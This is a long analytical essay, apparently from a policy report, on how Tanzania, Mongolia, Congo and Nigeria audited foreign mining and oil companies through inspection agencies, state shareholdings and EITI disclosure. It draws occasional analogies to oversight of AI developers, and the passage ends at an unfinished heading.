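The government first hired a private firm, Alex Stewart, to audit four large gold mines. The contract dates from June 2003 and ended in June 2007, after a two-year extension, according to the *GAP operations guidebook*, a manual for gold auditors. The firm charged 1.9 per cent of the market value of the gold the mines exported. The royalty on gold was 3 per cent, according to IISD, a research institute, so for every $100m of gold the state collected about $3m and paid the firm $1.9m. Readhead puts the fee at 64 per cent of royalties, and more than $10m for 2003.

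A fee based on value gave the firm no reason to understate the gold's value, but the fee rose with the gold price even if the work stayed the same. At that rate, checking the roughly $1.6bn of gold that Tanzania's major mines exported in 2015 would have cost the state about $30m.

The public learned little from this spending. Critics of the mining companies cited a 2003 audit by the firm as evidence of tax evasion, but IISD reported that the government had not published it. According to the Mail & Guardian, prosecutors accused two ministers, Basil Mramba and Daniel Yona, of extending the firm's contract and ignoring a team set up to review it. They also accused Mramba of wrongly exempting the firm's local subsidiary from about $9m of tax. A court sentenced both men to three years in prison in 2015, and Mining Technology reported that they would appeal.

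After 2007 the energy and minerals ministry took over the work but paid too little to attract people with the right skills. So in November 2009 the government created a separate body, the Tanzania Minerals Audit Agency, which could pay slightly more than the civil service.

### In the gold room

The agency had 114 staff, including 41 engineers and mineral technicians, 13 financial and tax specialists and three gemologists. It stationed staff at every large mine in the country. It cost about $4.8m a year, less than half what Alex Stewart charged for 2003, and covered far more mines.

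The Tanzania Minerals Audit Agency's *Annual Report 2015* describes the resident inspectors' routine. Whenever a mine smelted gold, inspectors took samples and watched workers pour, mark and weigh the bars. At mines that also produced copper concentrate, which contains gold, they watched workers weigh the concentrate and load it into containers. The samples went to the agency's laboratory in Dar es Salaam. The agency then calculated a provisional royalty, which the company had to pay before exporting the cargo, and later compared its own assays with the mine's. In 2015 the major gold mines produced 2,412 gold bars and filled 2,296 containers, and the agency collected 3,302 samples from them.

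In March 2015, an outside accreditation service based in Botswana certified that the laboratory met the international standard for testing laboratories.

### Matching the gold with the accounts

The agency's clearest success came from comparing its inspectors' records with a company's books. In 2012–13 its financial auditors noticed that one company had declared much less sales revenue in its accounts and tax returns than the inspectors had verified. They told the tax authority, which raised the company's taxable income by $86m and its tax, at 30 per cent, by $25.8m.

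The difference involved hedging, which means fixing a sale price in advance. Finding it required both the company's books and the weights of the gold. The books alone would have shown sales that matched the contracts, and an inspector with only the weights would have known what the gold was worth but not what the company reported to the tax authority.

A mismatch does not prove cheating, because a company that lost money on a genuine hedge would also report less than the market value. The agency therefore began to insist that companies sell at arm's length prices and get the finance ministry's approval before any special arrangement. This also leaves a dated record of each hedge.

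Tanzania had reason to worry about this. Readhead (2016), in *Transfer Pricing in the Extractive Sector in Tanzania*, reports that a presidential committee visited the Resolute gold mine in January 2008 and found it selling gold at $530 an ounce. The company said it had hedged at that price, and the committee later discovered that the other party to the hedge was a sister company. Readhead gives the market price as about $1,200, which must be a mistake, because the agency's price table shows that gold averaged $872 in 2008 and did not average more than $1,200 until 2010. The gap was still large, but it was probably nearer $350 an ounce than $670.

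In 2013 the agency found that another company had merged the income of two projects, although each had its own agreement with the government and its own tax terms. Merging can cut tax sharply. If one mine makes a profit of $100m while its owner spends $100m building another, the combined accounts may show nothing to tax. The company agreed to separate the projects and paid $39m for 2007 to 2011. To discover the merger, the agency needed an auditor who understood mining agreements and had read both of them, but it did not need to weigh any gold.

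Together the two findings brought in $64.8m, about 7 per cent of mining tax receipts between 2009 and 2015. If the agency had cost $4.8m a year for its first six years, the total would have been about $29m, so these two cases alone would have paid for it twice over.

Specialists also helped where there was no public price. One mine sold tanzanite, a blue gemstone, to a related company in Mauritius, which resold it for about twice as much. The agency's auditors and a gemologist worked out what the Mauritius company contributed and proposed an adjustment, and the tax authority issued an assessment. But the agency was short of money for training. It also had no database for checking the cost of equipment, and its auditors sometimes looked up the price of expensive machines on the internet.

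### Why did mining tax rise?

Readhead reports that corporate income tax from mining grew from $1.25m in 2008–09 to $296m in 2013–14. The agency existed for most of that time, but it cannot be credited with most of the increase.

The average gold price rose from $872 an ounce in 2008 to $1,669 in 2012, and was still $1,411 in 2013. Mining activity expanded, and by then several companies had recovered their investments and started to make taxable profits. In 2012 the tax authority also set up its own team for mining, oil and gas. The audit agency's annual report lists among its achievements 680.5bn shillings of corporate tax that its audits helped to collect between 2009 and 2015. The Geita mine alone paid 502.7bn of this, or 74 per cent, and it only began paying corporate tax in 2009.

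Even the size of the increase is uncertain. By the agency's count, large mines paid 283bn shillings in taxes of all kinds in 2014, or about $170m at that year's exchange rate. This is well below the $296m Readhead gives for corporate tax alone, perhaps because the two figures cover different companies.

Royalties from large gold mines also grew, from $32.8m in 2009 to $63.2m in 2015. Higher export values and a higher royalty rate account for nearly all of this:

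2009: 3% × $1,110m = $33m

2015: 4% × $1,625m = $65m

Export quantities give little sign that inspectors raised export values by finding gold that mines had previously hidden. The mines exported 1.25m ounces in 2006, when Alex Stewart was still auditing them, and 1.24m in 2010, the agency's first full year. The agency's claim that its testing made companies more honest is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it, because a mine that expects an inspector may never try to cheat.

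### Two auditors and an export permit

The agency could find unpaid tax, but only the tax authority could demand it by issuing an assessment. In 2015 the agency sent the authority queries about $239m of expenses and payments, including $95m of capital spending that it thought companies had wrongly deducted. The tax due would have been only a fraction of that sum, and the authority had to decide whether to pursue it.

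Some companies thought answering the agency was a waste of time because it could not settle anything. The Citizen's *'Makinikia' and economic liberation*, an opinion article, calls the agency expensive and says it duplicated the work of the tax authority and the commissioner for minerals. One company took a kinder view because an early visit from the agency could alert it to a mistake in time to correct it before the tax authority imposed a penalty. The state would lose the penalty in such cases but collect the tax sooner.

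In 2010 the two bodies signed an agreement that confirmed the tax authority's lead on tax. They met every quarter and carried out one joint audit. But in 2016 tax officials still had no access to the agency's online production database, which the agency was reluctant to share because of confidentiality. This was a serious weakness, because the agency had made its $86m finding by comparing production records with tax returns. With access, tax officials could have run the same comparison for every mine each year.

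The record-keeping rules also differed. Mining law required companies to keep records of capital spending for the life of the mine, but tax law required only five years. When the agency questioned an old cost, the tax authority sometimes replied that it had already closed the assessment.

The agency's strongest power was to advise the commissioner for minerals to withhold export permits from a company that did not cooperate with an audit. Geita exported $630m of gold and silver in 2015, so each day without a permit would have delayed about $1.7m of sales. Kenya's petroleum officials could make no comparable threat when Tullow's cost statements arrived years late.

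Withholding an export permit works well to make a company produce its records but poorly to settle how much it owes, because the company suffers the same loss whether it has hidden a shipment or merely disagrees about an invoice. A company that cannot afford to stop exporting may therefore pay a weak claim.

### Was there 3 kilograms of gold in each container, or 28?

In March 2017 Tanzania banned exports of mineral concentrates because the government wanted companies to smelt them in the country. The ban stranded 277 containers belonging to Acacia Mining, a London-listed company that ran the Bulyanhulu and Buzwagi gold mines. President John Magufuli appointed a committee of eight scientists and other experts to examine what was in the containers, and a second committee of lawyers and economists to work out what the exports had cost the country.

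The president's committee of scientists reported in May that the concentrate held an average of 1,400 grams of gold per tonne, or 28 kg in a 20-tonne container. Acacia's published information implied 3.3 kg per container. The state's audit agency had recorded an average of 200 grams per tonne, or 4 kg per container, according to TanzaniaInvest's *Tanzania President Remove Minister Following Investigation on Mineral Sand Exports*. The agency's figure was therefore much closer to the company's than the committee's was.

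On the day the report came out, Magufuli dismissed the energy and minerals minister, dissolved the agency's board and suspended its head. In June the second committee applied the findings to 61,320 containers exported since 1998 and concluded that the government had lost $31bn.

Forstater and Readhead (2017), in *Inflated Expectations about Mineral Export Misinvoicing are Having Real Consequences in Tanzania*, gave five reasons for doubting the committees.

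They first pointed out that the containers represented about a month's production, yet 28 kg in each would come to 7.8 tonnes, roughly what the two mines reported producing in a year. The committee's results also implied that the mines produced almost three times as much iridium, a rare metal, as the whole world used.

The implied output and the geology made this even less believable. Acacia's three Tanzanian mines would have been producing more gold than AngloGold Ashanti's 19 mines, and mines of this type do not normally contain much iridium. Acacia also said that Buzwagi was running out of gold worth mining, according to Mining Weekly's *Acacia says committee's findings on its Tanzanian gold exports inaccurate*.

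A fraud on this scale would also have needed many accomplices, because several parties tested the same concentrate. Inspectors normally took four samples from every container. Acacia had one, which the testing company SGS verified. The agency tested another, and the smelter buying the concentrate received a third. The inspectors kept the fourth as an umpire sample, which, under the usual practice, a neutral laboratory tests if the parties' results differ too much. Acacia's accounts also had to satisfy auditors and regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States.

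The committee had also priced the concentrate wrongly, by counting the value of every element in it. Smelters pay only for the metals named in the contract, which in this case were gold, silver and copper. But this error explains only a small part of the gap between the committee's value of $1.36m per container and the figure of about $0.15m based on Acacia's data. Gold accounted for $1.11m of the committee's total, so the dispute was mainly about how much gold the containers held.

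Finally, the missing exports would have been worth almost $4bn a year, but there was no trace of that money in Acacia's accounts. Its shareholders also did not act as if they had learned that the mines were worth several times what they had thought.

Some of these arguments rely on Acacia's own data, and Readhead had earlier written the favourable study of the agency, so neither source was neutral. But the arguments about quantity and money are hard to rebut. If Acacia hid 25 kg of gold in each container, it must either have given the gold to the smelter or received secret payments for it over many years.

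### The government's case

Tanzania's government had good reason to think that Acacia paid too little tax. Between 2010 and 2015 the company paid $444m in dividends but no income tax in Tanzania. This has a partly innocent explanation, because a special dividend of $252m came from new investors when the company listed its shares, and Tanzania allowed Acacia to deduct its entire $4bn investment, plus 15 per cent, before it paid any income tax.

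That leaves $192m of dividends. Forstater and Readhead suggest that Acacia may have moved profits through a finance company in Barbados that lent money to the mines at interest, though they could not confirm this without more detailed accounts. If they were right, the committee was looking in the wrong place, because an inspector who tests every container correctly still learns nothing about the interest on those loans.

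The committee also criticized the inspections, advising the agency to seal containers immediately after sampling them. Someone could otherwise add richer material after the samples were taken, and all four samples would give the same wrong result.

The committee also distrusted the people doing the work. In 2011 the agency had advised against building a smelter because Tanzania produced too little concentrate to justify one. MLiA's *Tension in Tanzania's Gold Mining Industry*, an article from the University of Cape Town, reports that the committee said the officials responsible were compromised. People who believe this will see the similarity between the agency's figure and Acacia's as evidence of collusion, while people who trust the agency will see it as evidence that both are roughly right. More samples from the same inspectors would not have persuaded either side.

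Fresh samples might have settled what was in the containers. The government and Acacia could have opened them together, taken new samples, split them and sent some to a foreign laboratory they both approved. Acacia asked for an independent review, but the dispute moved on to tax and negotiation. Few people in Tanzania were free to press the issue. The government closed a weekly magazine for two years after it questioned former presidents' role in the original mining agreements.

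An umpire sample is useful only if both sides trust whoever takes and stores it. If a developer and a regulator disputed a test of an AI model, an outside laboratory would likewise need an unaltered copy of the version they had tested, made and stored by someone both sides trusted.

### A bill for $190bn

In July 2017 the tax authority sent Acacia's subsidiaries a bill for about $190bn. Mining Weekly's *Acacia gets almost $200bn adjusted Tanzanian tax assessments* (2017) breaks this down into about $40bn of tax and $150bn of penalties and interest. The bill was about four times Tanzania's annual economic output and more than twice the $83bn that the second committee had given as the true value of all concentrate exported since 1998.

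In October Acacia's main owner, the Canadian company Barrick Gold, agreed to a framework under which Acacia would pay $300m and the state would receive a free 16 per cent stake in the Tanzanian business. TanzaniaInvest's *Barrick and Tanzania Reach Agreement Over Acacia Tax Row* (2017) notes that Acacia had not yet approved this, but the dispute eventually ended on those terms. The $300m was less than 1 per cent of the tax claimed, even excluding penalties. The shares were only partly a concession, because a law passed that July already gave the state at least 16 per cent of every company with a large mining licence.

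The settlement did not establish how much gold was in the containers, so it is weak evidence for either side. The export ban was costing Acacia up to $1m a day, which gave it a reason to pay even if it had declared all the gold. The government, for its part, accepted a tiny fraction of what it said it was owed.

### What became of the agency

Tanzania's *Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act, 2017* gave the agency's work to a new Mining Commission and, on paper, made the inspections stricter. The commission had to post a resident officer at every mine, and a tax official had to be present when the mine valued its minerals, which could have closed the gap between the two agencies' records.

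In practice the state measured less than before. The National Audit Office's *Development and Management of Mechanisms for Collection of Revenue in Mining Sector*, published in 2022, found that the commission had 13 of the 157 resident officers it needed. The government laboratory had stopped its service after the agency's break-up and did not resume it until the 2020–21 financial year. Results for a batch of 125 samples from Bulyanhulu, one of the two mines at the centre of the dispute, took more than two years. The laboratory had 13 of the 23 staff it needed and no technicians, and it did not qualify for international accreditation.

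By May 2021 the laboratory had received 1,686 gold samples, tested 999 and sent out results for only 401. By November the commission had finished comparing assays and royalties for one of six large gold mines, North Mara, which paid an extra $407,000. At a 6 per cent royalty and a 1 per cent inspection fee, that corresponds to about $5.8m of undeclared value, which is small for a mine that exported $335m of minerals in 2015. The commission's financial auditors, whose predecessors had made the $86m finding, examined only one large mine in three years.

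The commission's revenue rose from 335bn shillings in 2018–19 to 585bn in 2020–21 and beat its target every year, even though much of the gold the state had sampled remained untested in its laboratory. Over that period, Tanzania produced about a third more gold, the gold price went up, and new government-run markets brought more small miners into the system.

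## What does a state learn as a shareholder?

After its dispute with Acacia, Tanzania held a 16 per cent stake in the company's mines. Shares can give a state knowledge that an audit clause does not. A director nominated by the state receives the budget before the board votes on it and can question the managers who wrote it. State nominees may also sit on committees that monitor construction and can ask the board to commission a review when something goes wrong.

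But the other owners can outvote a minority shareholder. Directors usually have to keep board papers confidential, so a state nominee who sees a worrying schedule may not be free to pass it to the tax office. And most of what directors read comes from the managers they supervise. All three limits mattered at Oyu Tolgoi, a copper and gold mine in southern Mongolia.

### Who controlled Oyu Tolgoi

The Mongolian government owns 34 per cent of the mine through a state company, Erdenes Oyu Tolgoi. Until 2022 the other 66 per cent belonged to Turquoise Hill, a Canadian company listed on the stock exchange, and the mining group Rio Tinto owned 50.8 per cent of Turquoise Hill. Rio Tinto's indirect share of the mine was therefore slightly smaller than Mongolia's:

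50.8% × 66% = 33.5%

Rio Tinto nevertheless ran the mine. Its majority stake in Turquoise Hill let it choose that company's directors, and Turquoise Hill could nominate six of the mine company's nine directors. The state could nominate three, according to a summary of the investment terms by News.mn. The foreign investor also nominated the managers and collected a fee based on the project's capital and operating costs. Such a fee rises when a project goes over budget, so the manager has less reason to economise.

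A separate operating committee decided which resolutions reached the board. Turquoise Hill and Rio Tinto each had two seats on it, Rio Tinto's chairman had the casting vote, and the state had no seat. The Pentwater Funds, which had invested in Turquoise Hill and later sued Rio Tinto, describe this arrangement in their *Third Amended Consolidated Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024). They also allege that the Mongolian directors once tried and failed to reopen the bidding for a contract to sink two shafts, which had gone to a firm that employed the spouse of Rio Tinto's head of procurement at the mine.

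### The overrun

About 80 per cent of the value of the mine's reserves is deep underground. Work on the underground mine restarted in 2016 with a budget of $5.3bn, and the owners expected sustained production to begin in early 2021. In July 2019 Rio Tinto and Turquoise Hill announced that production would start 16 to 30 months late and that the project would cost $1.2bn to $1.9bn more. In December 2020 Rio Tinto put the cost at $6.75bn. It blamed rock that was weaker than expected, which had forced it to redesign part of the mine.

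Mongolia's 34 per cent share of the $1.45bn overrun was about $493m. Turquoise Hill had lent the state the money for its part of the construction costs at interest, so every delay also added to the state's debt. *Rio Tinto, Mongolia agree to replace Oyu Tolgoi expansion plan* describes fears that the ore would run out before the state received any dividend.

According to the investors' lawsuit, people inside Rio Tinto knew about the delays long before the state did. The company's Technical Evaluation Group, which reviews its large projects, reported a five-month delay in November 2017. By October 2018 it was warning that the delays would leave the project more than $1bn short of funds. That month the two companies announced that production would start two quarters late and that the budget had not changed. Judge Liman (2022), in *Opinion and Order*, let part of the case proceed, but at that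 stage he had to assume the allegations were true. The parties later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

Even a director who read every monthly progress report could have missed the problem. The complaint alleges that Rio Tinto reduced the reported delay from 14 per cent to 5 per cent by revising the schedule. Suppose a project should be 51 per cent complete but has reached 37 per cent. If managers change the target to 42 per cent, the gap falls from 14 points to 5 without anyone doing more work. A director would have to compare each report with the original schedule to notice this.

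The board did receive one clear warning in December 2018, when it approved an increase in the target cost of the main engineering contract from $240m to $360m. It is unclear how the Mongolian directors voted, or whether anyone explained to them why this cost had risen by 50 per cent on a project that was supposedly on budget.

### Insiders

Richard Bowley, an experienced mining executive, joined Rio Tinto in 2017 to investigate the mine's problems. By his account, he presented the delays and overruns to senior staff in London in February 2018. On 17 July, Rio Tinto announced that its major projects were on track. Two days later, Bowley wrote to one of the senior staff that the project was 12 months late and $300m over budget. Rio Tinto dismissed him in January 2019. A compliance manager then spent six days investigating his complaints and found no breach of the company's rules.

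Maurice Duffy, whose firm had coached Rio Tinto's executives for about a decade, had heard similar things from senior people at the mine. In September 2017 he gave the company's head of human resources a document containing their comments, including "Delays and cost over-runs are understated in Mongolia". Duffy says she told him to drop the matter. He ended his firm's contract that December.

Both men had fallen out with Rio Tinto, and Bowley brought an employment claim against it, so their accounts need independent support. The July 2019 announcement confirmed that the project was late and over budget, and Bowley's estimate turned out to be too low. The announcement did not show which executives had known.

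Mongolia's government benefited from these warnings only late and indirectly. The Australian Financial Review reported in May 2019 that a whistleblower had made allegations about the mine, and in July that Rio Tinto might have known of the problems for a year. The companies disclosed the overrun about a week after the second article, but the timing doesn't prove that the article forced them to. Bowley did not report to Mongolia's financial regulator until March 2020. He said his contract had bound him to confidentiality while Rio Tinto still employed him but gave him nothing to do. Laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies also have to address confidentiality terms like these.

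### The review of 2020 and 2021

On 30 November 2020, the mine company's board set up a committee to find out what had caused the overrun. The state company and Turquoise Hill each nominated two of the committee's four members. Mining Journal's *Oyu Tolgoi board sets up review of cost blowout and delays* reports that the committee had six months to choose outside experts and submit recommendations. The board asked the shareholders and Rio Tinto to cooperate fully and to share in confidence any reports they had on the overrun.

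Mongolia's three directors could not have won this vote alone. Turquoise Hill became their ally because it had begun to quarrel with Rio Tinto. Mining Weekly's *Oyu Tolgoi board orders independent review of cost overruns* reports that Turquoise Hill had started arbitration earlier that month over how to finance the mine, and that Pentwater was accusing Rio Tinto of mismanaging costs. Turquoise Hill's chief executive, Ulf Quellmann, publicly supported the review. He resigned in March 2021, and Pentwater alleges that Rio Tinto forced him out.

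The committee hired eight mining specialists, called the Independent Consulting Group, and two other experts checked their work. The group compared the 2016 plan with Rio Tinto's 2020 estimate and submitted its report in August 2021. The group found no evidence that the rock differed significantly from the owners' 2016 forecast, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto mismanagement caused cost overrun at Mongolian mine*.

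The consultants attributed most of the overrun to management. Planners had underestimated the cost of piping, electrical equipment, a heating plant and workers' accommodation. Shaft 2, the main route for moving people and equipment underground, had design and fabrication errors. The resulting delays raised indirect costs, such as supervision. The report also cited an analysis that found a 2 per cent chance of meeting the revised schedule of 2017 and a 0 per cent chance of meeting that of 2018.

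Rio Tinto refused to release the Technical Evaluation Group's reviews, which the consultants believed would have been extremely useful. It did not let them interview current or former staff or contractors, and it limited technical discussions to questions they had submitted in advance. They could not speak to the main contractor on Shaft 2. That contractor had not been required to write monthly reports, an omission the consultants called "staggering".

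Rio Tinto was understandably careful, because investors in Turquoise Hill had sued it in New York six weeks before the board set up the committee, and anything it handed over might have become evidence. But through the lawsuit, the investors later obtained some of the material that experts working for the mine's own board had requested and not received. Their complaint, which draws on documents Rio Tinto produced in the case, quotes a Technical Evaluation Group report that put the project 15 months behind schedule. A government with shares in an AI developer might find it just as hard as those experts did to obtain internal documents, such as the company's safety reviews, unless a law or contract gave it a right to them.

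### Rio Tinto's objections

Rio Tinto rejected the main finding. Its head of projects, Mark Davies, wrote to Mongolia's justice minister that the consultants had taken too narrow a view of how rock conditions affected the project. He said Rio Tinto had openly reported the other problems, such as those in the shaft, to its partners. He also argued that the consultants had given too little weight to the cost of developing a local workforce, which was 96 per cent Mongolian, a far higher share than planned.

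The point about the workforce is reasonable, since Mongolia benefited from those jobs. The evidence about the rock is mixed. In October 2018 Rio Tinto's head of underground mining wrote in an email that ground conditions were "as expected" overall. The company said in February 2019 that it now had more detailed data, so the earlier email does not show that its later account was false. A former geotechnical engineer at the mine told the investors that the ground was dangerous and that the early studies had lacked the data to plan for it. If that is right, the rock probably did cause trouble, but Rio Tinto could have foreseen more of it. The reviews Rio Tinto withheld might have helped to settle the question, possibly in its favour.

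### What Mongolia gained

In December 2020 Mongolia's parliament called for better terms, and the government soon threatened to cancel the 2015 agreement on the underground mine. The partners settled in January 2022. Turquoise Hill waived the $2.4bn the state company owed it, according to Morningstar, and the board approved the next stage of underground work. Parliament also required Rio Tinto and Turquoise Hill to cooperate better with the state company in monitoring that work.

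The waiver's face value was almost five times Mongolia's share of the overrun, but it was probably worth less because the state might have taken decades to repay the loan. The review may have strengthened Mongolia's position, but parliament had made its demands eight months before the consultants reported.

Later in 2022 Rio Tinto agreed to buy the rest of Turquoise Hill for about $3.3bn, and it now holds the whole 66 per cent. The purchase removed the ally that had made the review possible. To get another review, Mongolia would need the votes of directors Rio Tinto appointed.

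Rio Tinto, which had called the investors' claims "completely without merit", agreed to pay $138.75m to settle their lawsuit, according to Reuters' *US judge set to approve Rio Tinto's $138.75m Mongolia mine settlement* (2025). A judge gave final approval in October 2025. The settlement compensated Turquoise Hill's shareholders, not the Mongolian state.

Mongolia won further concessions in 2026. In May Rio Tinto agreed in principle to halve its management fees and stop overlapping charges. On 30 June it agreed to cut the interest rate on shareholder loans to the mine from 10.5 to 7.9 per cent. Shuud.mn's *Монгол Улс "Оюу толгой" төслөөс ашиг хүртэх боломж нээгдлээ* (2026) gives the Mongolian side's estimates that the two changes will save the mine $8.4bn and bring the country about $4bn. That is more than Mongolia's 34 per cent share of the saving, probably because lower costs also increase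 the mine's taxable profit. The two sides also agreed in principle that dividends would start in 2026. Rio Tinto confirmed the interest rate cut and said the partners would work to bring forward payments to shareholders.

Mongolia had known about both charges for years without needing an investigation, because the project agreements provided for them. It lacked the bargaining power to change them.

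### Gécamines and its partners

Gécamines, the state mining company of the Democratic Republic of Congo, holds minority stakes in copper and cobalt mines that foreign partners run. It signed an *Amended and Restated Shareholders Agreement* (2005) for the Tenke Fungurume mine. In 2021 the government was still arguing with the mine's majority owner, the Chinese company CMOC, about how much metal was in the ground. CMOC owed Gécamines extra payments if the reserves grew, and Gécamines accused it of understating the reserves, which CMOC denied. In 2023 CMOC agreed to pay $800m over six years and to guarantee at least $1.2bn in dividends.

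Gécamines also had a stake in Kamoto, a mine run by the commodity trader Glencore. The mine owed so much to Glencore companies that in 2018 Gécamines asked a court to dissolve the venture. Glencore agreed to turn $5.6bn of the debt into shares, and Gécamines received $150m to settle older disputes.

In both cases the state seems to have gained more from pressure than from its seat on the board. The settlements do not prove that Gécamines' claims were right, but a shareholder with good access should not have to threaten its partners to resolve questions about reserves and debts, which are among the most basic facts about a mine.

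### When the owner is also the regulator

A state that owns shares loses some of the benefit of enforcing its rules. If Mongolia's tax authority collects an extra $100m from the mine, the state bears $34m of the cost through its 34 per cent stake, so the government gains only $66m overall. If a safety inspector stops work for a month, the state's dividends arrive later. A government with shares in an AI developer would face a similar conflict if its regulator wanted to delay a profitable model for more tests.

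Mongolia was strict with Oyu Tolgoi despite being a shareholder. It threatened to cancel the 2015 agreement and pursued a tax claim that went to arbitration. But it was not receiving dividends at the time, so it had little income to protect. Its conflict of interest could grow once regular dividends begin.

Norway separated its roles as owner and regulator early. In 1972 it created a state oil company, Statoil, to make money and a Petroleum Directorate to supervise the industry, while a ministry set policy. Since 2001 another state company, Petoro, has managed the government's direct stakes in oil fields. Petoro pays the state's share of the costs and votes on the partners' plans, but it operates no fields. The directorate has the legal power to demand data from every company, so it does not depend on the state's shares for information.

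This does not remove the conflict entirely, because the same government still earns money from the shares and appoints the regulators. It also takes many skilled people, and a country with only a few petroleum specialists may have to choose between one competent body with a conflict of interest and two that cannot do their jobs. Malaysia gave its national oil company, Petronas, both commercial and supervisory roles and still built a successful industry.

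## Did publishing payments and contracts help regulators?

Mongolia's directors at Oyu Tolgoi could read papers that they were not free to share. Since the late 1990s, anti-corruption campaigners have instead pushed for companies and governments to publish what they pay, receive and agree, so that anyone can check it. In *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments*, Healy and Serafeim found that oil and gas companies very rarely disclosed their payments to governments unless they had to. They took this as a sign that companies and investors expected disclosure to be costly.

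The best-known scheme is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a standard that host countries adopt voluntarily. EITI (2023) counts nearly 60 participating countries. In these countries, oil and mining companies report what they paid the government, government agencies report what they received, and an independent accountant compares the two. Since 2021, EITI countries have also had to publish new contracts. Some home countries require disclosure too. Laws passed by the European Union in 2013 and Canada in 2014 make large extractive companies publish their payments to every government, project by project.

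A finance ministry can use an EITI report to check whether a company's payments reached the treasury. A tax official in Ghana can use the company's own report to see what it paid for a similar project in Tanzania. The official can also look up the tax rates and audit deadlines that another ministry agreed to in a published contract. But even together, these documents would not show whether the company's costs were real.

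### When both figures are wrong

In an EITI reconciliation, the accountant sends forms to the companies and the government agencies. Each company lists its payments, and the tax agency or central bank lists its receipts. The accountant matches the entries, asks for bank statements where they differ, and publishes any remaining difference. This can expose an official who diverts a tax payment.

Comparing what a company says it paid with what the government says it received can't show whether the company paid enough. If a company cuts its tax from $120m to $90m by overstating its costs, it reports paying $90m, the central bank reports receiving $90m, and the accountant records a difference of zero. The missing $30m appears in neither figure because the overstated costs reduced the tax bill before the company paid it.

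EITI's early guidance recommended comparing only cash payments, because host governments usually could not estimate what companies owed them. In *Nigeria's Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Shaxson (2009) called this potentially a major flaw. Rules requiring AI developers to publish safety information could have the same weakness, since a published test score will match the one in a regulator's files even if nobody has checked whether it is accurate.

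### Nigeria's $16m gap

Nigeria committed to EITI in November 2003 and went well beyond matching company payments to government receipts. It hired accountants to examine oil revenue from 1999 to 2004, the physical flow of oil, and how government agencies managed the industry.

Hart Nurse's *Financial Audit 1999-2004* (2006) compared what companies said they had paid with what the central bank said it had received. In April 2006 the accountants reported a difference of $232m. After further searches through receipts and bank statements, they reduced this to $16m out of $95.5bn, or 0.02 per cent. The largest unexplained item was a $6.9m royalty payment that Shell's Nigerian company reported for February 1999 and the central bank could not find.

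Many observers thought such a small gap was not credible in an industry known for corruption. One person told Shaxson that companies and officials had probably colluded to produce "beautiful figures". Bright Okogu, the director of Nigeria's budget office, attributed the small gap to the way buyers paid for the state's own oil. They paid into an account in New York that the state oil company could not spend from, so there was little chance to divert the money on the way.

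The accountants warned that they could not detect a payment that both sides had left off their forms, so they could not rule out collusion. Their total also includes $2.25bn of general taxes, such as value added tax, for which they had only the companies' figures. The table lists these taxes as a perfect match, although nobody had confirmed them with the government.

### Costs, royalties and missing barrels

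Hart Nurse compared tax returns with audited company accounts and found that, between 1999 and 2004, six companies deducted about $2.1bn more in operating costs on their returns than their accounts showed. The companies did not satisfactorily explain the difference, $924m of which came from Chevron's main Nigerian company. If all of the $2.1bn had been improper, and the profits had been taxable at 85 per cent, the state would have lost about $1.8bn, more than 100 times the gap that the reconciliation found.

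That result is very unlikely, because tax rules and accounting rules treat some spending differently and the two sets of figures should differ. Some companies sent more information after the deadline, but only Elf gave the accountants the line-by-line explanation they wanted. Like most of the disputed costs in Guyana, the $2.1bn is the amount companies had not explained, rather than the amount they had overcharged.

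Royalties should have been simpler, but officials and companies did not agree on how to calculate them. The petroleum regulator used the oil produced at each field, while companies used the amount they exported. Companies also averaged the density of oil from several fields, and often chose their own price instead of the one supplied by the state oil company. As a result, there were three estimates of how much Chevron had underpaid:

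| Who made the estimate | Period | Chevron's apparent underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum regulator | 1999–2004 | $29m |
| Joint team from three state bodies | 2000–2004 | $45m |
| Hart Nurse | 1999–2004 | $133m |

Some of the errors went against the companies. The regulator itself calculated that Mobil had overpaid by $261m and Shell by $193m. The joint team claimed a total of $510m from 11 companies, but Hart Nurse could not verify the claim because it never received the underlying data.

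The accountants also found that companies had deducted $108m of charges for flaring gas (burning it off at the well) from profits taxed at 85 per cent. This saved them about $92m in tax, so the state in effect paid most of the penalty. Hart Nurse thought the charges should be deducted under ordinary company tax, at 30 per cent. The companies replied that the law let the minister permit flaring in return for a fee, which made the charge a normal business cost. The accountants advised the tax agency to settle the question for the whole industry, with legal advice if necessary.

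The physical audit was less successful. Thieves were taking an estimated 100,000 to 500,000 barrels of oil a day, much of it before it reached the export terminals. To measure the loss, the auditors needed to know how much oil left the fields, but that information was unreliable. When auditors tried again for 2005, many companies sent field figures they had calculated backwards from the amounts at the terminal. Such figures match the exports however much oil disappears in between.

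### What Nigeria did next

The tax agency and the oil companies agreed on a new standard tax return, starting in 2006, that required the companies to reconcile their tax figures with their accounts. Members of parliament used audit data to question the petroleum regulator at public hearings about the sale of oil licences. David Goldwyn, a consultant who had advised Nigeria on the audits, told Shaxson that government record-keeping had improved dramatically, though others saw a smaller change.

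A more thorough audit of costs was meant to follow. It would have checked, for example, whether Chevron paid as much for a helicopter as Shell did, and whether both paid more than companies in Kazakhstan. It was not finished because the board in charge became inactive and there was no money. The audit of 2005 was ready in 2007 but did not appear until August 2009.

In 2007 Nigeria's parliament gave the country's EITI body a permanent legal basis and the power to ask companies for their production costs. But the law barred the body from using the information in any way that harmed a company's contractual or proprietary interests. A company could argue that almost any challenge to its costs did so. People Shaxson interviewed believed oil companies had lobbied for this wording.

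Okogu told Shaxson that separate work in a small oil and gas accounting office saved Nigeria more than $1bn, which some observers credit to the audits. He and four staff calculated what companies would owe if they followed their agreement with the state. Under the agreement, the government was supposed to say how much it would keep once oil passed $30 a barrel, but when that happened, nobody in government raised the matter and the companies kept quiet. Okogu's team worked out that the companies owed $326m for 2004, and the president sent them a letter demanding payment. With 2005 and 2006, the total came to $1.25bn.

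A senior oil executive disputed this, saying that the companies had paid the money but recorded it at the wrong time. If Okogu is right, his team of five, with a copy of the agreement and the president's support, did more than the published reconciliation could have, because the team started from what the companies owed rather than what they had paid.

Shaxson concluded that the audits greatly improved public knowledge of the industry but that it was hard to see how this had led to better government. He wrote this only three years after the main audits, and he warned that such reforms might take many years to work.

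### Did companies pay more?

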